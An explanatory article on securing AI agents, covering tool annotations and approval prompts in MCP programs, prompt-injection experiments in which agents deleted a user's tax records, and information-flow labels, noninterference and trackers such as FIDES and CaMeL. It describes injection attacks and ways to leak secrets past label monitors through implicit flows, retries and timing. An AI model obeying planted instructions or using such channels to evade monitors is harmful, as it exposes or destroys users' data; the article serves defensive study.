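Of the 41 programs, 32 had no approval step. A destructive hint changed nothing in 39 of the 41, because the program either asked for approval even on ordinary calls or never asked. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, was the only program with a fixed rule that used the destructive hint. The code editor VS Code skipped its approval prompt for tools marked read-only. Copilot ignored the labels on confidential emails because of a software error, but most of these programs ignore the hints by design. Their developers often leave approval to whoever builds on the toolkit, and 12 of the 16 toolkits offer a way to add it.

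The researchers then tested what happens when a prompt injection reaches such a program. They asked agents to list some notes and delete one called "old draft". The returned list contained a planted instruction to delete the user's tax records as well. With four inexpensive models running in four toolkits, the agents deleted the tax records in 479 of 960 runs. A fifth model, from DeepSeek, never did. When the server's only safeguard was a truthful destructive hint, all 180 attempts to delete the records succeeded.

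In another version, the server refused to delete anything unless the call included a confirmation flag. The model could set this flag itself, so the flag was a declaration by the agent. Even when the planted text did not mention the flag, 127 of 169 attempts succeeded, so the planted instruction to delete was usually enough to make the model confirm the deletion too.

Yao and colleagues also estimated how much the hints could achieve if orchestrators used them. They paired a sample of 269 destructive tools with the 25 applications and found that, by default, 60.7% of the combinations would run the tool without anyone's approval. That share would fall to 5.4% if every application asked a person for approval unless the server had marked the tool as read-only or non-destructive. The remaining cases are destructive tools that their servers mark as safe, so the 5.4% is also a rare estimate of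 how often the hints are wrong. This error rate is at least 10.6% across all 41 programs once the researchers include destructive tools that their automatic search missed.

The change would also produce many unnecessary prompts. Among combinations with tools that looked destructive but were not, the share that triggers a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. The study did not measure whether people read the prompts.

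The results describe default settings in open-source programs, and users or companies can switch approval on. Adding seven closed-source applications, assessed from their documentation, lowered the share without approval from 60.7% to 47.5%. The calculation gives every application equal weight, however many people use it.

### How errors arise without malice

Many of these errors can happen by accident. A developer may change a tool's code and forget to update the description, or describe a planned feature and never finish it. Errors can also arise when a developer writes no description, because the Python software kit for building MCP servers then uses the comment at the top of the function, which programmers usually write for each other. If there is no comment either, the tool has no description. Shi and colleagues found 2,170 tools without a description.

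Developers may also disagree with users about what is worth mentioning. Shi and colleagues give the example of a weather tool that stores each city a user looks up and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer may see this as a harmless way to improve recommendations, while the user believes the tool only fetches a forecast.

On servers with several inconsistent tools, 66% of those tools had the same type of fault as most of the others on their server. Shi and colleagues suggest that shared templates and habits are the reason.

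Safeguards can also fail because the server and the orchestrator each rely on the other to provide them. Yao and colleagues quote a server for the mapping program QGIS that skips its own confirmation "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". Most of the orchestrators they examined do not gate these calls by default.

### Vetted registries and trusted servers

The evidence partly supports the view that companies should use only servers that a registry has vetted or that they already trust. In Shi and colleagues' study, 183 servers (8.27% of the total) accounted for 60.30% of inconsistent tools, so a registry could remove most known cases by reviewing those servers. Li and colleagues found few severe mismatches among the most popular servers. Shi and colleagues recommend that registries require evidence that a tool's description matches its code and reject tools with significant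 undisclosed side effects.

A marketplace category such as "Official" or "Featured" does not show that anyone has compared a server's description with its behaviour. Li and colleagues found a complete match for only 17 of 41 "Official" servers (41%) and 15 of 37 "Featured" servers (41%), compared with 52% of all servers. Both groups are small, and it is unclear from the category names what the marketplaces checked, but these results give no reason to assume that such servers are described more accurately than others.

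Marketplace scanners also mostly search for malicious code, but an honest skill can still lead an agent to do something the agent's owner would forbid. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) describes a test with 53 skills that every scanner had rated clean, although their instructions included an action that the researchers' permission rules prohibit. An agent given these skills attempted such an action in 23 cases. Pandey and colleagues similarly found that four in five of the skills with the greatest potential for harm showed no sign of malicious intent.

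A review also covers only the version that the reviewer saw. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, the protocol has no built-in way for an orchestrator to check that a tool is still the one its user approved. The operator of a remote server can change the code without changing the description. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) notes that users consent to a skill's description and instructions as they stand at installation, but the permission persists. A company can reduce this risk by using a fixed version and reviewing each update, which is easier for software on its own computers than for a remote service.

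Vetting therefore helps most when the reviewer compares the declaration with the code, ties the result to a particular version and knows that the orchestrator will act on it. Even then, the declaration describes the tool, not the data that passes through it. Suppose a registry requires the developer of the PDF converter to disclose the upload. Alex's policy engine can then ask for confirmation before the agent uses the converter, but it still cannot distinguish Priya's sales figures from the canteen menu. For that, it needs a label on the file and a rule for what happens to the label when the agent combines the file with other data.

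## The mathematics of labels

A rule for combining labels has to work for any two pieces of data, including pairs that nobody expected an agent to combine. The model in Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) has a set of labels, a relation that specifies which flows between labels are permitted, and an operation that gives the label of combined data. Denning showed that the labels in a consistent policy must form a mathematical structure called a lattice.

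### Order and join

Write A ⊑ B if data with label A may flow to a place with label B. A then lies at or below B, and B is at least as strict. The relation must be a partial order, which means that it meets three conditions:

- A ⊑ A for every label, because data may stay where it is.
- If A ⊑ B and B ⊑ C, then A ⊑ C. A program that may copy a file from A to B and then from B to C can already move it from A to C, so a ban on the direct copy would be inconsistent.
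- If A ⊑ B and B ⊑ A, then A and B are the same label. Otherwise the company would have two names for one restriction.

The order is partial because some labels are incomparable. For example, data may not flow between the payroll files and the medical files in either direction.

The join of A and B, written A ⊔ B, is the label for data derived from inputs labeled A and B. It must lie at or above both labels. Denning justifies this with a program that stores the sum of two numbers, a and b. If b is zero, the stored result is a, so its label must be at least as strict as a's. Similarly, an agent's summary of two emails may be a word-for-word copy of one of them.

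The join A ⊔ B must also be the lowest label that both A and B may flow to. If A and B may each flow to C, then A ⊔ B may flow to C too. A program could copy both inputs to C separately and combine them there, so a stricter label would add no protection. Only one label can be the lowest, because two such labels would each lie at or below the other and would therefore be the same. A lattice therefore cannot allow a list of names and a list of salaries to reach the same place separately while forbidding the combined list from reaching it.

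In a lattice, every two labels have a join and a greatest lower bound, the highest label at or below both. Denning showed that a finite partial order with a lowest label and a join for every pair also has a greatest lower bound for every pair. The lowest label suits public data, which may go anywhere. Costa and colleagues need only the joins for their agents. The order in which an agent reads its sources does not affect the joined label, so code can label a text based on ten documents by joining their labels one at a time.

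The join depends only on the inputs' labels, not on what the program does with the inputs. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule by default to text written by a language model and describes it as a conservative over-approximation. Because of this over-approximation, simple tracking also blocks harmless replies.

### Two-point labels and their product

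The smallest useful lattice for confidentiality has two labels, public (L, for low) and secret (H, for high), with L ⊑ H. Public data may flow to a secret place but not the reverse, and anything derived from both is secret.

The corresponding lattice for integrity has the labels trusted (T) and untrusted (U), with T ⊑ U. Untrusted is the higher label because a higher label means fewer permitted uses, and a policy lets untrusted data influence fewer actions than trusted data. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted.

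An agent needs both kinds of label, so Costa and colleagues combine the two lattices into a product. Each label is a pair, and one pair lies at or below another only if each of its parts lies at or below the matching part of the other. The join of two pairs is the pair formed by joining their matching parts.

| Label | Example | Labels it may flow to |
|---|---|---|
| (T, L) trusted, public | The company's own press release | All four |
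| (T, H) trusted, secret | Priya's sales figures | (T, H) and (U, H) |
| (U, L) untrusted, public | A stranger's web page | (U, L) and (U, H) |
| (U, H) untrusted, secret | A text based on both of the above | (U, H) only |

The two middle labels, (untrusted, public) and (trusted, secret), are incomparable, and their join is the top label, (untrusted, secret). In the GitHub leak, the agent read an outsider's issue, which had the first label, and then a private README, which had the second. Any comment it wrote afterwards had the top label, and a public page accepts no secret data, trusted or untrusted.

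### Bell-LaPadula and Biba

The best-known rules for enforcing such an order on programs are those Bell and LaPadula developed for military computers at MITRE in the 1970s. Rushby (1986) restates them precisely in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*. The simple security property lets a program read data only if its user's clearance is at or above the data's label. The *-property (pronounced "star property") adds that an untrusted program may read only at or below its current level and write only at or above it.

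Without the *-property, a malicious program could copy a secret file into an unclassified one, and anyone could then read the copy without violating the simple security property. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) gives an example in which Tom lets Dick read a private file but wants to keep it from Harry. Harry gives Dick a text editor that secretly copies the file and grants Harry access to the copy. Ordinary permissions allow every step, because Dick may read the file, create new files and share them. Under the *-property, an editor running at the secret level can only produce secret copies, which Harry cannot open without a secret clearance.

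The *-property does not apply to people. A person with a secret clearance may write an unclassified document, because people in the model are trusted not to include secrets. An AI agent acts on behalf of a person, but here it resembles Harry's editor, because outsiders can influence what it does.

*Secure Computer Systems* (Bell, 1974) introduced a program's current level so that one comparison could replace a check against every file the program had open. Similarly, the policy engine can check a proposed call against the joined label of an agent's conversation instead of checking it against every message the agent has read.

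Biba described the corresponding rules for integrity in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (MITRE, 1977). They reverse the directions in which data may flow under the confidentiality rules, to keep unreliable data out of places that others rely on.

| | Bell-LaPadula (levels of secrecy) | Biba's strict integrity (levels of trust) |
|---|---|---|
| A program may read | At or below its own level | At or above its own level |
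| A program may write | At or above its own level | At or below its own level |
| The rules prevent | Secret data reaching a less secret place | Unreliable data reaching a more trusted place |

Mathematicians call such a pair of rules dual. Sandhu points out that the difference disappears if the integrity levels are inverted, with the least trusted at the top. Data then flows upwards in both lattices, and a single mechanism can enforce their product. That is why T lies below U. A system still needs separate labels for secrecy and trust, because applying both sets of rules to a single label would restrict each program to data at exactly its own level.

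Strict integrity would forbid a trusted agent from reading a stranger's email. MITRE's 1977 report also describes a low-water-mark policy, which allows this but lowers the program's integrity to that of the least trusted data it has read. Labels that change during an agent's run follow this pattern. The report calls this behaviour "rather disagreeable", because a program can lose the right to modify objects it needs and can only recover by starting again.

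Purdue University's *Access Control* course notes describe a limit to the duality between confidentiality and integrity. A program must read a secret to leak it, but it can produce unreliable data even when all its inputs are reliable. A model that has seen only trusted emails can still invent a sales figure, and the tracking code will label it trusted.

### Sets of readers and writers

Levels cannot protect data from someone with the same clearance. If Harry also had a secret clearance, the Bell-LaPadula rules would not stop him from reading the copy. Similarly, a label such as "internal" would not keep Priya's sales figures from Marco.

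Costa and colleagues therefore use a richer confidentiality label, the set of people allowed to read the data. The join of two such labels is their intersection. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text based on both.

The order on these labels is reverse inclusion, so S ⊑ R means that S contains R. Smaller sets are therefore higher, and the join of two sets is their intersection. The lowest label is the set of all users, since everyone may read the data, and the highest is the empty set, since nobody may.

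Before the agent sends data with reader set S to a set of recipients R, the policy engine checks that S ⊑ R, which means that every recipient must belong to S. A programmer who mistakes ⊑ for ordinary set inclusion will instead check that every member of S is a recipient. Suppose the agent proposes to send Priya's figures, labeled {Alex, Priya}, to every employee. The correct check blocks the message because some employees are not in {Alex, Priya}, but the mistaken check allows it because Alex and Priya are both employees.

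In the mailbox, Priya's message has the label {Alex, Priya} and Marco's question has the label {Alex, Marco}. After the agent has read both, the joined label is

{Alex, Priya} ⊔ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

Marco is not in this set, so a reply to him fails the check. If Priya had copied Marco on her message, its label would have been {Alex, Priya, Marco}, the join would have been {Alex, Marco}, and the reply would have passed.

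The thank-you note to Priya now fails too, because she isn't allowed to read Marco's question. If the agent had read only Priya's message, the note would have passed.

An integrity label can also be a set, listing everyone who may have contributed to the data. The join of two such labels is their union, because a text based on two documents may contain contributions from the writers of either. The order is ordinary set inclusion, so a larger set of writers is a higher label.

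Suppose the mail server labels colleagues' messages as trusted and outside mail as untrusted but readable by everyone. Before the agent opens the stranger's email, its conversation has the label ({Alex}, T). Opening the email changes the label to ({Alex}, U), so the readers stay the same but the conversation is no longer trusted. If the label used a set of writers instead of T or U, its second part would be {Priya, Marco, the stranger}, which would also record whose text may have influenced the agent.

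Costa and colleagues describe a policy for each component. The confidentiality policy requires that all recipients be allowed to read the data. The integrity policy requires that only trusted data has influenced the decision to act and the values in the call.

| Messages read | Joined label | Proposed message | May all recipients read it? | Trusted data only? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya's | {Alex, Priya}, T | Thank-you note to Priya | Yes | Yes |
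| Priya's and Marco's | {Alex}, T | Sales figures to Marco | No | Yes |
| The same two, with Marco copied on Priya's | {Alex, Marco}, T | Sales figures to Marco | Yes | Yes |
| All three | {Alex}, U | Priya's message to the stranger | No | No |
| All three, with Marco copied on Priya's | {Alex, Marco}, U | Sales figures to Marco | Yes | No |

A company must decide how to combine the two answers. If it requires both, only the first and third messages go out. Kolluri and colleagues require only one for tools that send data, because they reason that an attacker can't have prompted a message written only from trusted data. Their rule blocks the message to the stranger but lets the agent send Marco the figures in the second row, even though sending them is the model's own mistake.

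The number of possible labels grows quickly with the number of users, and 20 users give more than a million reader sets. This is rarely a problem, because code can compute an intersection when it needs one without listing every set. Few of the possible labels also occur in practice. Sandhu cites a military system that used only 21 of the 1,024 labels allowed by its four levels and eight project categories.

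### Labels that name owners

The joined label {Alex} no longer shows why Marco may not read the reply or who could give him permission. *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997) describes labels that keep this information. They are designed for people who share data with programs they distrust and who have no common authority to set the rules.

In the decentralized label model, a label consists of one or more policies, each listing an owner and the readers that owner permits. Priya's message would have the label {Priya: Alex}, which means Priya owns the restriction and lets Alex read the data. Marco's question would have the label {Marco: Alex}. Their join, {Priya: Alex; Marco: Alex}, keeps both policies, and a reader must satisfy both. Each owner also counts as a reader under their own policy, so the permitted readers are {Priya, Alex} ∩ {Marco, Alex},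 which is again {Alex}.

The two kinds of label differ in who can release the data. Priya can add Marco to her own policy without asking anyone else, which lets Marco read the reply. She cannot change Marco's policy, so the reply still cannot go to her. With levels, someone with authority over the whole system would have to lower the label.

A disjunction category label can also require several people to act together. *Disjunction Category Labels* (Stefan, Russo and colleagues, 2012) expresses restrictions as logical formulas about people or organisations. Each label has one formula for secrecy and one for integrity. According to the documentation on Hackage, a package library for the programming language Haskell, the secrecy formula specifies which combinations of people may make the data public, and the integrity formula specifies which combinations have vouched for it.

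Suppose the sales figures may be released either by Priya alone or by Alex and the finance director together. The software stores this condition as a series of "or" groups linked by "and":

(Priya or Alex) and (Priya or the finance director).

Priya satisfies both groups, while Alex satisfies only the first and needs the finance director for the second. Neither a level nor a plain reader set can express this condition.

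Logical implication orders the labels. Data may flow to a place with a stricter secrecy formula, meaning one that implies the data's own. For example, "Priya and Marco" implies "Priya", so data that needs only Priya's consent for release can flow to a place where release needs consent from both. The join links two secrecy formulas with "and", because releasing the combined data needs everyone's consent. It links integrity formulas with "or", because if Priya vouches for one source and Marco for another, neither has vouched for the whole text.

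Stefan and colleagues illustrate the need for such labels with a tax program called WebTax. Bob fears that the program will send his financial data to others, while the program's author fears that Bob will learn the contents of a proprietary database. Ranking data by secrecy can't express these concerns, because each side wants protection from the other. A tax return computed from both sources must carry both restrictions.

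### Why a flat list of classes is not enough

The nuclear licensing protocol of Dave and colleagues requires the agent to choose one of four classes for each message. Suppose the agent summarises two documents, one marked proprietary and the other Safeguards Information. If it marks the summary proprietary, the summary loses the special physical and access controls for Safeguards Information. If it chooses Safeguards Information, the label no longer shows that the text contains a company's trade secrets. Their advice to inherit the stricter class works for public and proprietary data, but their list does not rank proprietary data against Safeguards Information.

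Sandhu describes the general case as a policy of isolated classes, in which data may not flow between classes and the join of two different classes is undefined. Code that tracks labels would therefore have to stop at the summary or ask someone to choose a label.

One way to give every pair of classes a join is to add a lowest class for public data and a single highest class for all mixtures. The highest label does not show which restrictions apply to a mixture, so a summary of mixed data may go only to people cleared for everything.

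A more precise fix is to make each label a set of classes, with union as the join. Denning gives the example of a system with medical, financial and criminal records, in which a text based on medical and financial data may flow only to a place whose label includes both. The three non-public classes in the nuclear protocol would give eight such labels, from the empty set for public data to the set of all three. A larger set is stricter here, unlike with reader sets, because the label lists restrictions rather than permitted readers.

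If a company defines only some of these combinations, two labels may have no join. Suppose it has labels for "finance", "legal", "finance, legal and board" and "finance, legal and personnel", but none for "finance and legal". A summary of a finance document and a legal document could take either of the longer labels, and neither is lower than the other. Sandhu notes that adding the missing labels can always turn a partial order into a lattice.

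Ranking the classes also works. Microsoft 365 ranks its sensitivity labels, so the join of two labels is the higher one. But if a takeover plan and a medical file are both marked Highly Confidential, a summary of the two gets the same label, even though only someone cleared for both should read it.

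## Tracking labels through an agent's run, and what that guarantees

A lattice specifies how to combine labels, but it protects data only if code applies it at every step of a run, as Microsoft's planner FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System) does. Costa and colleagues built FIDES by first adding label tracking to a basic agent loop, in which the model reads every tool result in full, and then adding ways to hide data from the model. The basic loop is enough to explain how tracking works and what it can guarantee.

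### The tracking loop

Code attaches a label to each message in the conversation, each tool call, each argument of a call, and each item the tools store, such as an email or a calendar entry. A tool result can have a single label or separate labels for its parts. For example, a mail server can verify a sender's address, so the address can be trusted even if the body of the email can't be.

The system message and the user's request normally start with the lowest label, trusted and public. The loop then repeats four steps:

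1. The planner adds the latest message to the conversation and joins its label to the context label, which covers everything the model has seen so far.
2. The loop sends the conversation to the model, along with the tool descriptions, and gives the model's reply the join of their labels. The descriptions normally have the lowest label, so the reply has the context label.
3. If the reply is a tool call, the policy engine checks the labels of the call and its arguments before anything runs.
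4. If the call passes, the tool runs. The loop labels the result, which becomes the next message.

In the formal description, a forbidden call ends the run. In Costa and colleagues' tests, the code instead blocked the call and notified the model so that it could try another way.

The second step treats every reply as if it drew on everything in the conversation. This overstates the influence of most messages, but code cannot determine exactly which ones the model used. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists separating these flows as an open research problem, because language models mix all their inputs.

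Other trackers follow a similar pattern. *SPA* (2026) describes the context label and the check before each call as typical of agents that alternate between reasoning and using tools. FlowSeal, the system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), puts the check in an interceptor between the agent and its tools. The interceptor updates its record of sensitive data after each read and examines the content and destination of each write.

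### The label on a tool's result

Suppose the model calls a tool f with n arguments. The loop labels the result with a join of everything that could have influenced it:

result label = ⨆ τ(x) for all x in R(f) ⊔ ℓ_f ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ

| Term | Meaning | When the agent opens Priya's message first |
|---|---|---|
| R(f) | The stored data that the tool may read | Priya's message |
| τ(x) | The current label of a stored item x | {Alex, Priya}, trusted |
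| ℓ_f | The label of the decision to call this tool | Everyone, trusted |
| ℓ₁ … ℓₙ | The labels of the arguments | Everyone, trusted |

The join is ({Alex, Priya}, trusted), so the result is as restricted as the message. The formula includes ℓ_f because the decision to call a tool can depend on earlier data. In the basic loop, ℓ_f and the argument labels all equal the context label, since the model writes the whole call after reading the whole conversation. They can differ when the planner can pass stored data to a tool without reading it.

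The loop also puts the result label on everything in W(f), the stored data that the tool may write. If the agent saves a note about the sales figures to a file, the file receives the restriction, and a tool that later opens the file returns the text with that restriction. Otherwise the agent could remove a label by saving data and reading it back.

R(f) and W(f) must include everything the tool *may* touch. An unnecessary entry makes labels stricter than they need to be, but a missing entry lets data pass through without its label. The loop cannot determine these sets, so someone who knows the tool has to supply them. For their tests, Costa and colleagues wrote wrapper functions that labeled data as the benchmark's tools read it.

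Labels on stored data must also outlast the run. In an example from *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026), an agent saves a confidential revenue forecast to its memory and, three days later, copies it into a report during a different session. A tracker that starts each session without the old labels has no record that the forecast was confidential. *MemLineage* (2026) addresses this by storing the label inside the memory entry and signing the two together, so changing the label invalidates the signature.

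### Two policies

In the loop, Costa and colleagues' integrity and confidentiality policies become conditions on these labels:

- **Trusted action.** The integrity policy lets a consequential call run only if the join ℓ_f ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ is trusted.
- **Permitted flow.** The confidentiality policy lets a call send an argument with reader set S to a channel with readers R only if S ⊑ R (everyone in R belongs to S). The channel's readers might be the recipients of an email or the members of a group chat.

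The company decides which tools are consequential and which send data. Costa and colleagues treat questions to the model and answers to the user as inconsequential, so the policy engine checks only tool calls.

Each policy stops some failures that the other allows.

| What the agent tries to do | Trusted action alone | Permitted flow alone |
|---|---|---|
| Forward Priya's message to the stranger, as the stranger's email instructs | Blocks | Blocks |
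| Delete Alex's mail, as the stranger's email instructs | Blocks | Allows, because no data leaves the mailbox |
| Ask Priya to pay a false invoice, as the stranger's email instructs | Blocks | Allows, if Priya may read everything in the conversation |
| Send Marco the sales figures by mistake, before opening the stranger's email | Allows | Blocks |

The permitted-flow policy limits the damage from prompt injection but does not prevent it. Even an agent under an attacker's control cannot send data to anyone outside the data's reader set. The trusted-action policy prevents the attacker from choosing the action at all. But a model can misread the user's intentions even when all its data is trusted, which is how the figures reach Marco. Although Costa and colleagues acknowledge this, they overestimate the model elsewhere in the paper when they argue that if a company enforces only the trusted-action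 policy, any forbidden disclosure happens in a trusted context and can be assumed to be intentional. A tool that sends private data therefore needs both policies if the company also wants to prevent the model's own mistakes.

### Label creep in Alex's mailbox

Suppose the agent opens Alex's messages one at a time, and the policy engine applies both policies to every email and calendar entry.

| Step | Context label | Decision |
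|---|---|---|
| Alex asks the agent to answer the mail | Everyone, trusted | |
| The agent opens Priya's message | {Alex, Priya}, trusted | Allow |
| It proposes a thank-you note to Priya | {Alex, Priya}, trusted | Allow |
| It opens Marco's question | {Alex}, trusted | Allow |
| It proposes sending Marco the figures | {Alex}, trusted | Block |
| It proposes telling Marco to wait for the official release | {Alex}, trusted | Block |
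| It proposes a reminder in Alex's private calendar | {Alex}, trusted | Allow |
| It opens the stranger's email | {Alex}, untrusted | Allow |
| It proposes forwarding Priya's message to the stranger | {Alex}, untrusted | Block |
| It proposes a second reminder in Alex's private calendar | {Alex}, untrusted | Block |

Label creep is the rise of the context label during a run until it blocks useful actions. Here it begins when the agent opens Priya's message, and it first does harm when the policy engine blocks the polite reply to Marco. After the agent reads the stranger's email, it cannot even add a reminder that only Alex will see, though it can still answer Alex in the chat.

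The final context label is the same whatever order the agent reads the messages in, but the agent can do more if it acts before the label rises. If it had opened the stranger's email first, the trusted-action policy would have blocked the thank-you note too. If the mail tool returns all three messages in a single result, the context label reaches its highest point after one call, and the agent cannot send any mail.

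Nothing in the basic loop lowers the context label, so the only way to reset it is to start a new run. Costa and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of the basic planner. FIDES reduces it by keeping restricted data in variables that the model does not read.

### Noninterference

The classic standard for what this checking should guarantee is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. As Rushby (1992) restates it in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, one group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does can influence what the second group later sees.

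To make this precise, let α be a sequence of actions by all users of a system and let v be an observer. Let purge(α, v) be the same sequence without the actions of anyone who must not influence v. The system is secure if, for every α and every action a that v might take next,

output(α, a) = output(purge(α, v), a).

Rushby describes the action a as an experiment that v performs to learn what has happened. The result must be the same as if the secret actions had never taken place.

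For agents, it is easier to compare two runs that differ only in their secret data. Noninterference then requires both runs to look the same to the observer. If Priya's message contained different sales figures, Marco would have to receive exactly the same emails.

A reply that only tells Marco to wait could meet this standard, because the agent might send it whatever the figures are. But code outside the model cannot determine whether the figures influenced the decision to send it, so to be safe it must treat every later action as dependent on every secret the model has read. According to Costa and colleagues, enforcing noninterference would essentially mean forbidding any tool that may write to a public place once any tool may have read a secret. An agent that had read one private email could no longer update a public web page, even if the update was unrelated to the email.

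Noninterference also forbids disclosures that the user wants. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of a calendar assistant that answers meeting requests with the times when its user is free. Those times are private data, and the replies depend on them, so the assistant's intended behavior violates noninterference.

Researchers have proposed definitions that allow such disclosures. *AgentSecBench* (2026) defines a form of noninterference with permitted leakage. Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never obeys outside text. The real agent counts as relatively secure if an attacker cannot use it to tell apart any secrets that the reference agent would keep indistinguishable.

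The calendar assistant passes this test even if a planted instruction makes it send the calendar, because the attacker could have got the same information by sending a genuine meeting request. But it fails if a planted instruction makes it add a password reset code, which the reference agent would never send.

Dongol also gave a computer-checked proof that supports the trusted-action policy. It shows that the agent is relatively secure against an attacker who sees the content and order of its messages if, by the first untrusted read, the monitor has permanently withdrawn every tool that an injection could call. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that the model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance.

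The result does not cover the basic loop, because Dongol's framework requires the plan to be fixed before the agent reads anything untrusted. Relative security also does not guarantee that the agent is useful, since a monitor that denies every call satisfies it.

### Explicit secrecy

FIDES meets a different standard, explicit secrecy. Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues (2016), in *Explicit Secrecy*, developed it to describe what taint trackers achieve. A taint tracker marks sensitive or untrusted data and follows the mark as a program copies and transforms the data. Two short programs show what it catches, where h is secret and l is public:

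- `l := h + 1` is an explicit flow, because the program computes the public value from the secret one.
- `if h = 0 then l := 1 else l := 2` is an implicit flow. Neither branch copies h, but anyone who sees l learns whether h is zero.

A taint tracker catches explicit flows, where a run copies data or computes with it, and ignores implicit flows, where the data affects which operations the run performs. Explicit secrecy makes the same distinction by considering only the operations a run performed on the data, and not the decisions that led to them.

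Costa and colleagues adapt the definition to agents. Take the tool calls that an agent has made up to some point in a run, and let g be their combined effect on the stored data. Let d₁ be the data as it was at the start, and let d₂ be any other data with the same public part. Write =_L for "the same in every public part". The run satisfies explicit secrecy if

d₁ =_L d₂ implies g(d₁) =_L g(d₂).

Explicit secrecy requires that repeating the same calls with different secrets produce the same public data. If the agent copies Priya's message to a public web page, the run violates explicit secrecy, because repeating that call with different figures in the message would produce a different page.

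Explicit secrecy rejects some programs that satisfy noninterference, so it is not simply a weaker form of it. Schoepe and colleagues describe a program that outputs h if h is zero and otherwise outputs 0. The program satisfies noninterference because it always outputs 0 and so reveals nothing about h. But when h is zero, the program runs the instruction "output h", and repeating that instruction with a different secret would give a different output, so explicit secrecy rejects the program. A taint tracker would raise the same false alarm.

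*We are Family* (Balliu, Schoepe and Sabelfeld) places taint tracking at one end of a range and full tracking of both data and choices at the other. Moving towards full tracking catches more leaks but blocks more harmless programs.

Costa and colleagues defend their choice partly by precedent. TaintDroid, first published in 2010 and described at greater length in *TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2014), monitors Android apps as they run. It can, for example, label a phone's location as secret and detect an app sending it over the network. An app can evade this tracking with implicit flows, a limit TaintDroid's developers accepted. They argued that using such flows to avoid detection is itself a sign of malicious intent, and that other methods, such as analysing the app's code, might reveal it.

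This defence is less convincing for agents. A model constantly makes choices based on what it reads, so a choice that depends on a secret is not a sign of malice. A model also has no readable code that an analyst could search for such choices.

The trusted-action policy is a better defence against implicit flows, which are most dangerous when an attacker can design them. An attacker who plants text in an agent's sources makes the context untrusted, so the agent loses access to its consequential tools. The remaining risks are the model's own choices in trusted contexts and any calls that the company has wrongly classed as inconsequential.

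### Choices that depend on secrets

Suppose Alex asks the agent to read Priya's message and, if sales have beaten the target, publish a prepared page inviting all staff to a celebration lunch. The first policy allows the call because the context is trusted, and the second allows it because the publishing tool takes no arguments to check. Everyone who sees the page can infer that sales beat the target.

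The run satisfies explicit secrecy because the same call with different figures would publish the same page. The loop would label the page as restricted to Alex and Priya, since the formula includes the decision's label, but only after the staff could see it.

One such choice reveals one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question, and ten choices could distinguish 1,024 possible values. In the basic loop, most outgoing calls contain text written by the model. That text has the context label, so the permitted-flow policy would block the calls. The gap is wider in FIDES itself, where the model can choose between stored public texts without writing anything, and each text keeps its public label.

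Other systems also try to track choices. CaMeL is an agent design in which a model writes a program and an interpreter runs it while tracking labels. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes an injected instruction meant to reveal whether a customer's account balance exceeds a threshold. If the program sends an email only when the balance is high, CaMeL blocks the email, because the condition depends on a secret.

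But a slightly longer program gets through. It sets two flags, `tmp` and `rich`, to true, and then takes three steps:

1. If the balance is above the threshold, set `tmp` to false.
2. If `tmp` is still true, set `rich` to false.
3. If `rich` is still true, send the email.

When the balance is high, the program skips the assignment in the second step. CaMeL raises a variable's label only when the program assigns to it, so `rich` stays public and the email goes out. Computer scientists have known about this kind of leak since the 1970s, but it is easy to reintroduce in a new interpreter.

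Garby and colleagues found a second leak outside the interpreter. When CaMeL blocks a program, an ordinary retry loop that does not track labels can run another attempt. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit. Most trackers allow a one-bit leak, but an attacker who can trigger retries freely can extract the whole secret.

Garby and colleagues' own language, LLMbda, closes the first gap by stopping a program before a secret-dependent choice can change a public conversation. They proved a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including agents that generate and run code. The guarantee is probabilistic, to allow for the randomness of language models, whereas Costa and colleagues' analysis assumes that a model always gives the same reply to the same input. Like most such guarantees, it permits a secret to influence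 whether a run finishes. Noninterference also still requires a program to keep secrets in a separate conversation if the main one is to remain public.

Cai and colleagues studied the other direction, where untrusted text influences the choice of an action. They built a benchmark of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks and compared NeuroTaint, their own detector, with a baseline modelled on FIDES. In 40 scenarios, the main evidence of influence was a changed decision rather than copied text. NeuroTaint detected the influence in 37 of these, and the baseline detected it in 17.

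These figures don't measure how often FIDES blocks attacks, because both detectors examined records of finished runs and the baseline looked for known paths from a source tool to a sink tool. In one of the scenarios that Cai and colleagues say FIDES would miss, a poisoned search result makes the agent send its research to an attacker's website. The loop that Costa and colleagues describe would label that call untrusted, because the model chose it after reading the search result. The trusted-action policy would then block the call if the company had classed the sending tool as consequential.

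### Timing, repetition and overlooked channels

An observer can also learn about private data from the timing of an agent's actions. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves the exact text of a reply, and each approval covers one message. A planted instruction makes the model try to send a private value just before the planned reply. If the value differs from the approved text, the monitor blocks the attempt and the reply goes out as planned. If they match, the monitor allows the attempt, so the same text goes out earlier, and then blocks the planned reply because the approval has been used.

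The attacker receives the same single message in both cases, but one step earlier in the second. An attacker who can time the agent's steps therefore learns whether the private value equals the reply, so the agent is relatively secure only against an observer who sees the messages but not their timing.

The number of actions can also reveal a secret. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes a program that fetches a harmless web page n times, where n is a secret number, so that n can be read from the website's access log. An interpreter can cap such loops, combine the requests into one, or ask the user before any action inside a loop whose length depends on a secret. Each remedy closes only one channel, and explicit secrecy does not cover timing or the size of network messages.

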